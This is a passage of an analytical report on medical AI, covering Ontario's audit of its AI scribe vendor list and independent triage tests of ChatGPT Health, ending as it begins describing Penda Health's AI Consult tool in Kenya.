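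Supply Ontario set up a "vendor of record" arrangement, a list of approved AI scribe suppliers from which clinics can buy at discounted prices. It took effect on 27 April 2025 and runs for three years. Doctors could still buy a scribe elsewhere or use none, so the list was useful to them mainly because somebody had vetted the products. In its launch notice, *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025), Supply Ontario promised products that "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy". OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, called the list "a curated selection" in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025).

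Some of the vendors had built their scribes on general language models. MarkiTech, for example, says it based its product on public models and added clinical data. A place on the list gave such companies a government endorsement they could show to every doctor in the province.

Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, examined the purchase as part of a wider audit, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on 12 May 2026. Her staff read the tender documents, the bids, the scores and the comments evaluators wrote at the time, but did not run their own tests of the scribes.

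### The scoring rule

Supply Ontario chose vendors in two stages. In the first, each vendor attested, in a signed statement offered in place of evidence, that its product met requirements such as security controls and the ability to write comprehensive notes. Vendors that did so moved on to the second stage, where they could earn up to 530 points and needed 371, or 70%, to join the list.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
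|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 12% | 45 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, including training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Independent security audit report | 20 | 4% | 7 |
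| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

The 159 points for domestic presence came from seven questions about things such as ownership, local partnerships and where the vendor had its headquarters. Each question was worth about 23 points on average, more than the whole accuracy test. A vendor could earn another 53 points by accepting Supply Ontario's standard contract without changes.

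No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could make up for a zero on one criterion with points from another. The table below shows the highest total a vendor could reach after scoring zero on certain criteria. Its first two rows differ because the scoring table splits security into three parts: 63 points for the controls themselves, 20 for an independent audit report and 10 for the threat and privacy assessments.

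| Vendor scores zero on | Highest possible total | Margin above the pass mark of 371 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, bias and the 63-point security row | 437 | 66 |
| Accuracy, bias and all 93 security points | 407 | 36 |
| Domestic presence only | 371 | 0 |

A vendor could therefore score zero on accuracy, bias and security and still exceed the passing score. A foreign company with no presence in Ontario would have needed a perfect score on everything else to pass.

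This arithmetic shows what the rule allowed, but the audit gives only average scores, and there is no evidence that any approved vendor scored zero on all three. Even so, an approved vendor with the average total of 405 could have lost all 12 of its accuracy points and still passed with 393. The accuracy test could decide the result only for a vendor within 20 points of the pass mark.

The weighting looks like industrial policy. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* quotes Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, calling AI "a global arms race" in which Ontario needed to lead. Favouring local companies is a commercial aim, but here it was the buyer's, and there is no public evidence that vendors asked for the weighting. They still benefited, because they got far more credit for being local than for writing accurate notes.

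### The accuracy test

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. The vendors ran the recordings through their systems on their own premises and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, a provincial agency, then judged whether each note was accurate and complete.

| Fault | Approved systems with the fault |
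|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed mental-health details in at least one note | 17 of 20 |
| Missed mental-health details in both notes | 6 of 20 |

Some of the inventions were additions to the treatment plan, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others were findings. One that the evaluators picked out was "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recording. A doctor who later read that note could reasonably conclude that somebody had checked for a lump.

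The last two rows of the table count the same fault in two ways. Eleven systems missed mental-health details in one of their two notes and six missed them in both, so 17 missed them at least once. The audit's text gives both figures, but its summary chart shows only the six. Later accounts seem to contradict each other because they use different figures. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reported 17 of 20, while C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting at which Spence spoke, reported 30%, or six of 20.

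Luck could explain all of the difference between the systems on this fault, so the six that failed twice were not necessarily worse than the 11 that failed once. Of the 40 notes, 23 (57.5%) lacked mental-health details. If every system had had that same chance of missing them in each note, about seven would have failed twice, ten once and three or four not at all, which is close to the actual six, 11 and three.

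Two recordings can show that a fault exists and that it is common among products of this kind, since so many vendors failed on the same material. But they can't show how often a particular scribe makes serious errors. A scribe that made one in a tenth of all visits would have an 81% chance of getting through both recordings without one, and a scribe that made one in half of all visits would still have a 25% chance. By the 95% standard applied earlier to Pieces' advertised error rate, two notes free of serious errors would rule out only error rates above 78%.

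For the same reason, "12 of 20 systems" does not mean that scribes record the wrong drug in 60% of visits. An actor may have mumbled one drug's name, causing most of the systems to mishear it. Any vendors that built on the same speech model, such as Whisper, could all have made the same mistake. Supply Ontario also did not use the recordings to test for bias, such as worse performance with some accents. It asked vendors to describe their controls for bias but did not require test results.

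A larger test would have been feasible. With 50 recordings, the 20 approved vendors would have produced 1,000 notes. One clinician could have checked them all in about five weeks at 12 minutes per note, the pace assumed earlier for Pieces' summaries. A vendor with no serious errors in its 50 notes could have claimed with reasonable confidence that fewer than about 6% of its notes would contain one.

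According to the audit, the clinicians' checks were part of the bidding process, so the evaluators had recorded the invented findings and wrong drugs before Supply Ontario approved the vendors. The C.D. Howe Institute's summary calls the checks "subsequent testing", which suggests that the faults were found after the purchase. The test was small, but it found faults that matter to patients. Under the scoring rule, those faults lost vendors a few points, which they could make up elsewhere.

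Supply Ontario could have asked the vendors to fix the faults and retake the test, or rejected any whose scribe recorded the wrong drug. The stricter rule would have excluded 12 of the 20 vendors. The audit does not report how many bidders were rejected, so readers cannot tell whether the approved scribes were more accurate than the rejected ones.

### Missing documents and missing demonstrations

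Much of the rest of the evaluation relied on the vendors' own statements. Supply Ontario's page about the list, *Tender-20123*, states that vendors had to provide at least one recognised security certification. Spence found that 11 of the 20 approved vendors had submitted none. Five had not submitted a threat risk assessment, which looks for weaknesses attackers could exploit, or a privacy impact assessment. The tender let vendors give a date for supplying such documents, and all 20 declared that they had them.

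The documents that vendors did submit may not have been very good. The approved vendors averaged 3 points out of 10 for the threat and privacy assessments. Even if the five that submitted nothing scored zero, the other 15 averaged fewer than 5 points. For the independent security audits, the evaluators checked whether the report had arrived on time and whether it listed any exceptions, but not whether the auditor had looked at risks specific to AI. They also accepted, without asking for proof, the vendors' assurance that patient data would stay in Canada.

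The accuracy test had a similar weakness. Evaluators did not watch vendors produce the notes, so vendors could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, or corrected the note by hand. Vendors had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but Supply Ontario did not ask for a live demonstration. Spence did not accuse any vendor of cheating, but if some did, their scribes were even less accurate than the results suggest.

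Live demonstrations were feasible. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, Canada Health Infoway used them in choosing vendors for its *AI Scribe Program*, a national scheme that paid for a year's licence for up to 10,000 clinicians. Eight of the nine vendors it chose were also among Ontario's 20. This is mildly reassuring about those eight, but Infoway also considered matters such as privacy and usability, so being selected is not a measure of a scribe's accuracy.

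Journalists soon found a problem with another approved vendor, ADGTech. The website for its product, ADGScribe, carried glowing reviews from a Dr. David Mehta and a Dr. James Wellington. In *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website*, Giancola and Vescera reported that no doctors by those names appeared to be registered in Canada, and that the reviewers' photographs appeared on other websites under different names. The company did not answer their questions. Fake reviews show the risk of relying on a company's own statements about its security, though they don't show that its scribe works badly, and these may have gone up after Ontario approved the product.

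Supply Ontario's website profiles Data Centre Intelligence, another of the original 20 vendors, as a reseller of Snowflake, a cloud data platform. The profile doesn't mention medical notes, though the company must have submitted some for the test. A doctor reading it would not learn that the company has an AI scribe.

### The replies

Crawford mainly answered that doctors review the notes and make the final decisions. He also said that the errors occurred only in testing and that the software was "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. In the same remarks, he said that doctors using scribes were saving five to seven hours a week. Spence had recently noticed a scribe running at her own appointment and had asked her doctor to check the transcript.

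Many doctors agree with Crawford about review. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, said that doctors have always had to check dictated notes and that scribes are no different. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared a scribe to a medical student who writes notes for a doctor to correct. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, said he had caught errors in his scribe's notes, including that a patient from Iran was from Iraq and that someone who had two drinks a week didn't drink.

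A doctor reviewing an AI scribe's note can spot an unfamiliar drug or an unexpected referral more easily than a missing detail. To catch an omission, the doctor has to remember, for example, that the patient mentioned feeling hopeless, and then notice that the note leaves it out. Missing mental-health details were the most common fault in Ontario's test, and they are probably among the hardest to catch in review. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) also argue in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy.

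If the safety of scribes depends on doctors reviewing the notes, the buyer has good reason to make sure they do. OntarioMD had issued guidelines telling doctors to check the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. Spence recommended adding a mandatory sign-off. This would interrupt doctors before a note went into the record, though a hurried doctor could still click the button without reading. There was little other protection, because AI scribes generally fall outside Canada's rules for medical devices. NHS England, by contrast, has told its organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

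Critics of the audit also objected to the age of the tests. Li dated them to 2024 and said that models had become much more accurate since. The audit doesn't date the tests, but they must have taken place before the list came into force in April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the scribes doctors use now. Will Falk, a consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated. He credited the government with leadership and warned that without a formal programme, doctors would use unsupervised consumer tools.

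He has a point about the alternative, because an official list can steer doctors away from unapproved tools. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool that a former employee had used recorded a discussion of patients at an Ontario hospital and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. But the age of the tests is a weaker defence of the purchase, because Supply Ontario had to judge the products as they were when it approved them. If scribes change so quickly, that is also a reason to retest them regularly.

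A spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 Ontario physicians used a scribe and that there were no known reports of patient harm. That is somewhat reassuring, because a scribe that often caused obvious injuries would probably have drawn complaints, but subtler harm would be difficult to trace. If a note omits a patient's low mood and another doctor relies on that note six months later, neither the doctor nor the patient is likely to blame the software.

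The spokesperson added that using a scribe was voluntary and required the patient's consent. But one participant at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting described a physician who had declined to see a patient because the patient didn't want a scribe used.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes themselves, thought the press had concentrated on the wrong finding. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn*, they argued that the most significant problem was the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified statements. Doctors can catch some mistakes in a note by reading it, but that won't show them where a vendor stores its data or whether its security works, so they need a buyer to check.

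### Changes since the audit

Supply Ontario rejected Spence's advice to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. It argued that the weighting was appropriate when the first stage's mandatory requirements were counted along with the second stage's scores. But vendors met the first-stage requirements by attesting that they did, so counting that stage adds little evidence.

The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, which could matter more than the weights. If accuracy had required the same 70% minimum as the total score, a vendor would have needed 14 out of 20, and the approved vendors averaged 12. However, the agency said the minimums were meant to emphasise security and privacy, and did not mention accuracy.

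Its other commitments varied in strength:

- It has written yearly independent security reports into all current scribe contracts.
- It will require vendors to supply the results of bias tests in future AI purchases.
- It will "consider" live demonstrations.
- It will work with vendors to find out whether a mandatory sign-off by doctors is feasible.

In January, four months before the audit came out, Supply Ontario (2026) invited new vendors to apply and barred those already on the list from applying. By July the list had grown to 29 vendors, including 18 of the original 20. Those 18 did not have to repeat the accuracy test to stay on the list. France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic, has called for the province to restart the process and make every vendor apply again.

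In July, Supply Ontario began choosing vendors for a larger purchase, a medical-record system that will serve primary care across the province, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario begins procurement for provincial EMR* (2026). Raza and Spithoff had urged the agency to apply the lessons from the scribes before that process started. Spence's office normally follows up on its recommendations after two years, which would be about May 2028, just after the first term of the scribe arrangement ends.

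## ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health is a part of ChatGPT that OpenAI built for health questions, and it can draw on a user's medical records and fitness apps. Patients read its answers at home and decide for themselves what to do, without the safeguard of a doctor who can check the output first, as doctors can with an AI scribe's notes.

Of the seven cases, ChatGPT Health is the clearest example of a general AI product moving into medicine. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) described it as one of several specialized products that OpenAI has built on its core models, along with a study mode for students and shopping tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) called it the company's biggest push into health care so far.

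| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | OpenAI gives a small group access and opens a waitlist |
| 9–11 January | Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York run the first independent test |
| 23 February | *Nature Medicine* publishes their results |
| May | OpenAI releases a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, to free ChatGPT users |
| 23 July | OpenAI begins releasing the product, now called Health in ChatGPT, to adults in the United States |

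### What OpenAI said it had tested

OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years. It said their work had shaped, among other things, "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". The company also said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

These two statements are hard to reconcile. Advising people how soon to see a doctor is triage, and someone with chest pain is unlikely to care whether OpenAI calls the answer a diagnosis. The disclaimer matters more legally, because it states the product's intended use.

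OpenAI's main evidence was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that it released in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it. They wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. The rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For a message about chest pain, a rubric might reward an answer that tells the user to call an ambulance and penalise one that suggests waiting for a few days.

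HealthBench is a better test than exam questions because it grades a written answer to a fairly realistic message. But most of the conversations are synthetic, and nobody has to read the answer and act on it. It therefore ranks low as evidence, alongside the vignette studies.

The announcement said that OpenAI evaluates the model behind ChatGPT Health with HealthBench, but it gave no score for that model and no results for the product. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that physicians had also helped run health-specific evaluations of ChatGPT Health and had reviewed its responses, but the results were not public.

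OpenAI first released ChatGPT Health to a small group, which was a sensible precaution, and said it wanted to learn from early users and refine the product. But OpenAI also planned to open the product to everyone "in the coming weeks" and named no test result that the product had to achieve first.

### The first independent test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that began two days after the launch. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes, two for each of 30 cases from 21 fields of medicine. One vignette in each pair gave only symptoms and history, and the other added test results, vital signs and examination findings.

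The team then ran every vignette 16 times, changing details that should not affect the advice. These were the patient's race (black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). The prompt required a choice even if ChatGPT Health would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two adjacent letters, and 96% of the responses to these vignettes matched one of the two. The other half had a single correct answer.

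| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| D: emergency room now | 4 | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

Most news coverage focused on the 52% in the bottom row, but the top row shows the opposite error. When patients with minor complaints gave only their symptoms, the product recommended more care than they needed in 61 of 64 responses. Some of this caution seems harmless. One of the four complaints was rectal bleeding in a young adult, and few doctors would object to seeing that patient.

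A relative's reassurance affected the advice only in the ambiguous cases, where it made the letter more likely to change. The team counted 40 changes in those cases, of which 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care.

### What the 52% rests on

The figure comes from 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes about two patients. One has an asthma attack, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

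| Vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 |

In all 33, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, the patient's breathing capacity was well below its usual level and blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which the researchers read as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often mentioned such warning signs but was then reassuring because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

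Race, sex and obstacles to care had no measurable effect on under-triage, so the 16 runs of each vignette were almost the same test. One peer reviewer objected for this reason that the 960 runs were not really separate tests. The 64 emergency runs are closer to two cases than to 64 separate ones. Without the asthma patient, the under-triage rate would have been 5 in 32, or 16%.

The same reviewer was concerned that the study had so few emergencies, so the team tested four textbook ones on 27 January: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, it failed to choose the emergency room in 33 of 192 responses (17%), although OpenAI may have updated the model between the two rounds.

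The 17% and 52% figures both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to write, so neither estimates how often the product fails its users. The 52% also leaves out suspected appendicitis, blood clots and internal bleeding, for which the physicians accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer in 382 of 384 responses to cases of that kind. The study gives good evidence that the product handled one developing emergency badly, and weaker evidence that it sometimes mishandled another.

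### Suicide-crisis messages

ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner below a response, with a link to the American suicide and crisis line. In the original test, the banner appeared in all 16 runs of one vignette about suicidal thoughts, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case. A reviewer thought this might be the most serious fault in the study and asked for more cases, so the team extended the test to seven scenarios.

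| What the patient described | Scenarios | Responses with the banner |
|---|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts and a method | 3 | 16 of 96 |
| Active suicidal thoughts without a method | 3 | 23 of 96 |
| Passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up | 1 | 2 of 32 |
| Total | 7 | 41 of 224 |

Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The data don't support so strong a claim. The banner was rarest for the patient with passive thoughts, and in each of the first two rows every appearance came from a single scenario. In their reply to the reviewers, the authors said they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. The banner was still unreliable at every level of risk.

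The written advice was much better than the banner. In the psychiatric vignettes with one right answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case in 1 of 64 responses. In March, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result for other models in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. Those chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), and 97% of all their errors were too cautious. The study's test messages typically ran to more than 500 words and included every relevant fact, which real messages seldom do. Still, both results suggest that the fault in ChatGPT Health was mainly whatever triggers the banner, and less the model's ability to recognize the danger.

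### The critique

OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. It also said it continuously updates the model.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the question format had affected the result. The team works in Australia, where ChatGPT Health wasn't available, so it tested other models.

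In their first study, five models assessed 17 new cases. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time in a format like Mount Sinai's, and 70.1% of the time when the message was written in a patient's style and they could answer freely. The effect was much larger in one asthma case, where GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper, which contained only this study, concluded that the format was to blame rather than the models' ability.

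The second study contradicted that conclusion. This time the team tested six models on Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes, and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately.

| Message | Answer | Right urgency, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's wording | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Mount Sinai's wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
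| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The models now scored worst when they gave free-form answers to natural messages, the format that had earlier seemed to improve their results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier claim did not hold in general, and they narrowed the paper's title.

The scoring method is part of the explanation. To compare free-text answers with letter answers, the team had two language models convert each free-text answer into a letter. For diabetic ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Mount Sinai's scale has no letter for same-day care, so the models often scored such answers as "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text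 miss on the emergency vignettes was same-day advice of this kind.

About 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on information that was missing from the single message but that the patient could check or report, and 37% included a question. Mount Sinai had instructed the product to answer without asking questions, and none of the Australian formats let the patient reply. The team considers a test with scripted replies the most important missing experiment.

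The critique makes the 52% figure hard to use as a general rate, but the same data count against ChatGPT Health. The team ran all 16 versions of Mount Sinai's symptoms-only asthma vignette through GPT-5.2 in the original format. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room all 16 times, while ChatGPT Health had chosen it once. On the asthma vignette with test results, all six models in the second study chose the emergency room in both runs, while ChatGPT Health had chosen it in 3 of 16.

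The format was the same, so it can't be the whole explanation. Mount Sinai's log lists the model behind ChatGPT Health as a version of GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and its size may be the reason. But not every large model did well. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency room in only 7 of the 16 symptoms-only versions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefer a comparison more favorable to ChatGPT Health, which missed only one of the four emergency vignettes when Mount Sinai used the plain version of each. But the plain version of the symptoms-only asthma vignette happened to be the only one of 16 versions that ChatGPT Health got right.

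Doctors may also disagree about the asthma patient. A physician who reviewed some of the answers for the Australian team did not think the emergency room was the only defensible advice for a patient who can still speak in full sentences. Mount Sinai's three physicians relied on asthma guidelines, and their case for the emergency room is stronger in the version with test results, which show raised carbon dioxide.

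Ramaswamy and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the critique, but a peer reviewer had already raised the same objection. The reviewer said real patients would not write such prompts and suggested letting the product answer freely. The authors kept the lettered answer choices because they could score them consistently, and acknowledged the limitation. They also argued that the product was unlikely to do better in real use because their vignettes were clearer and more complete than real messages. The Australian results give this argument mixed support. Messages in a patient's style lowered the score when the models answered freely and raised it when they picked a letter.

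### When people use the advice

Unlike these tests, Bean and colleagues' randomised study included people who had to decide what to do. Participants named possible conditions and chose how urgently to seek care. The models alone were correct about urgency in 56.3% of cases. People using the models were correct in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

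The chatbots of 2024 made people neither better nor worse at judging urgency than the sources they would otherwise have used. Bean and colleagues recommended testing with real users before any public release. The journal published their paper a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health.

Connected medical records could give the model an old diagnosis or a current prescription that the user forgets to mention, but they won't show a symptom that began that morning.

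*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm AI advice could do if someone followed it exactly. The study used 100 cases built from questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Specialists and other physicians rated thousands of possible actions, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters of that action agreed. Across 20 recent models and four specialised clinical tools, tested mostly in May and June 2026, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a vital test.

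In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of her cancer drug and wanted to keep taking it. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously giving the next dose, with other drugs to reduce the reaction.

Doing nothing would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any of the models. This is a fair argument for using AI where patients can't reach a specialist, though a patient without a chatbot wouldn't necessarily do nothing. The percentages measure potential harm rather than actual harm, and the automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it.

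NOHARM tests advice to doctors, so it applies to ChatGPT Health only indirectly. It does suggest that the problem of lost information affects doctors as well as the public. In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 available than without AI. But they often left out good suggestions it had made, and they scored below many AI systems working alone.

Only one of these studies tested ChatGPT Health, and it tested the January version.

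| Study | Systems tested | Date of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, with human users | August–October 2024 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | January 2026 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, second study | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 2026 |
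| Wu and colleagues | 20 recent models and four clinical tools | April–June 2026 |

### What was known at each release

In January the public had a benchmark for models, a description of the physicians' work and a disclaimer, but no published test of the product or study of patients using it. OpenAI could have run such a study, since it had already taken part in a study of a tool for clinicians in Kenya. Launching to a small group on this evidence was defensible, because early users can reveal faults before many people encounter them. The evidence did not justify the wider release that OpenAI expected within weeks.

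That release took 28 weeks. OpenAI has not said that the Mount Sinai study delayed it. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that during the trial period, people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated section. The company therefore changed the design so that ChatGPT can use health data in any conversation, with the user's permission.

*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), which OpenAI published in June, describes a comparison in which physicians reviewed 3,500 answers without a patient present. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above older models and above other physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. They also found that it missed fewer warning signs and fewer necessary referrals. This is directly relevant to the fault Mount Sinai found, and the newer models are probably better at spotting emergencies. However,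 OpenAI ran the comparison itself and did not publish an under-triage rate.

In July the company added that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark. The paper that introduced the benchmark, which Wu and colleagues cite, is subtitled "Evaluating Large Language Models on Real Clinician Chats". Success with clinicians' questions is weak evidence of success with patients' questions, for the reasons Bean's study made clear.

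OpenAI also said physicians had "extensively tested" the product with connected health data before the release, but it gave no figures. It did not say whether the new version would send the asthma patient to the emergency room, or whether the crisis banner had become reliable.

Answering those questions would have taken little work. Mount Sinai's prompts are public, and five people ran the original 960 in three days. OpenAI could have repeated them, along with the 224 about suicidal thoughts, and published the results on launch day. Mount Sinai said in February that its team would keep testing updated versions, but nobody seems to have published a retest of the July version.

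The connection to medical records is the product's main selling point, and it has had little independent testing. Mount Sinai's researchers typed test results into their messages instead of connecting records. Adding the results raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% in the vignettes with one right answer, mainly because fewer patients with minor complaints got needless warnings. It did not help in emergencies, which the product under-triaged in 56% of responses with test results and 47% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. A normal result may lead a model to underestimate how urgent a case is, so connecting records could make some answers worse.

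On the public record, the July release is harder to defend than the January one. OpenAI had a better model in July, but an independent test had already found specific faults. OpenAI still released the product to far more people, and it published nothing to show that it had fixed those faults.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in people connecting their medical records to ChatGPT, since someone who has connected years of records has a reason to keep using it. But no public document shows that OpenAI knew of these faults in January or hurried either release for commercial reasons.

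### 300 million people a week

OpenAI's strongest argument for the product is that people already ask ChatGPT about their health. The company counted more than 230 million people doing so each week in January and more than 300 million in July. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* describes the increase as growth, but some of it may reflect a new count, because OpenAI was still using the January figure on 18 June.

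These numbers cover everyone who asks ChatGPT a health question, including people who have never used ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai mistakenly said in its press release that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health, which then had only a waitlist and a small group of users. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) attributes the 40 million to ChatGPT as a whole.

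Fewer people would probably ask ChatGPT about their health if they had a doctor who answered promptly. Chatbots also handle many of their questions well. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, gives translating medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing for an appointment as examples. Withholding ChatGPT Health would not stop people from asking ordinary ChatGPT about chest pain, so a version with better safeguards could make them safer.

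With this many users, even small error rates matter. If one in 1,000 had an emergency in a given week, that would be 300,000 emergencies, and every percentage point of under-triage would mean 3,000 people wrongly told to wait. Excessive caution would also add to doctors' workloads. If 1% of users booked an unnecessary appointment, doctors would have three million extra visits a week. The one in 1,000 and the 1% are invented, because OpenAI has not published how many of its users have emergencies or what they do after reading an answer.

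Some of those 3,000 people would have waited even without ChatGPT, since the control group in Bean's study also tended to underestimate urgency. Measuring the product's effect therefore requires a comparison group, which a company with 300 million weekly users could recruit faster than almost anyone else.

OpenAI uses automated monitors to check billions of health messages a week for factual problems. In June it reported that the share of responses with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It didn't give the starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. These monitors check only the text, so they can detect a wrong dose but not whether the person with asthma went to hospital.

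## Penda Health's AI Consult in Kenya

About six months before launching ChatGPT Health, OpenAI co-published a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool on GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that Penda adapted only by writing instructions. When Penda introduced the current version in January 2025, it gave the tool to half of its clinicians and compared their work with that of the other half. None of the other six products is known to have entered medicine with a comparison group.

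Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. These officers treat people of all ages, often with no senior doctor to ask, so a second opinion could be especially useful to them.

### How the tool works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the process:

1. The clinician types into the patient's electronic record as usual. When she leaves one of five key fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends GPT-4o what she has written so far, without the patient's name.
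2. The software adds instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.
5. She keeps her decision or changes it. If she changes it, the tool checks the new entry.

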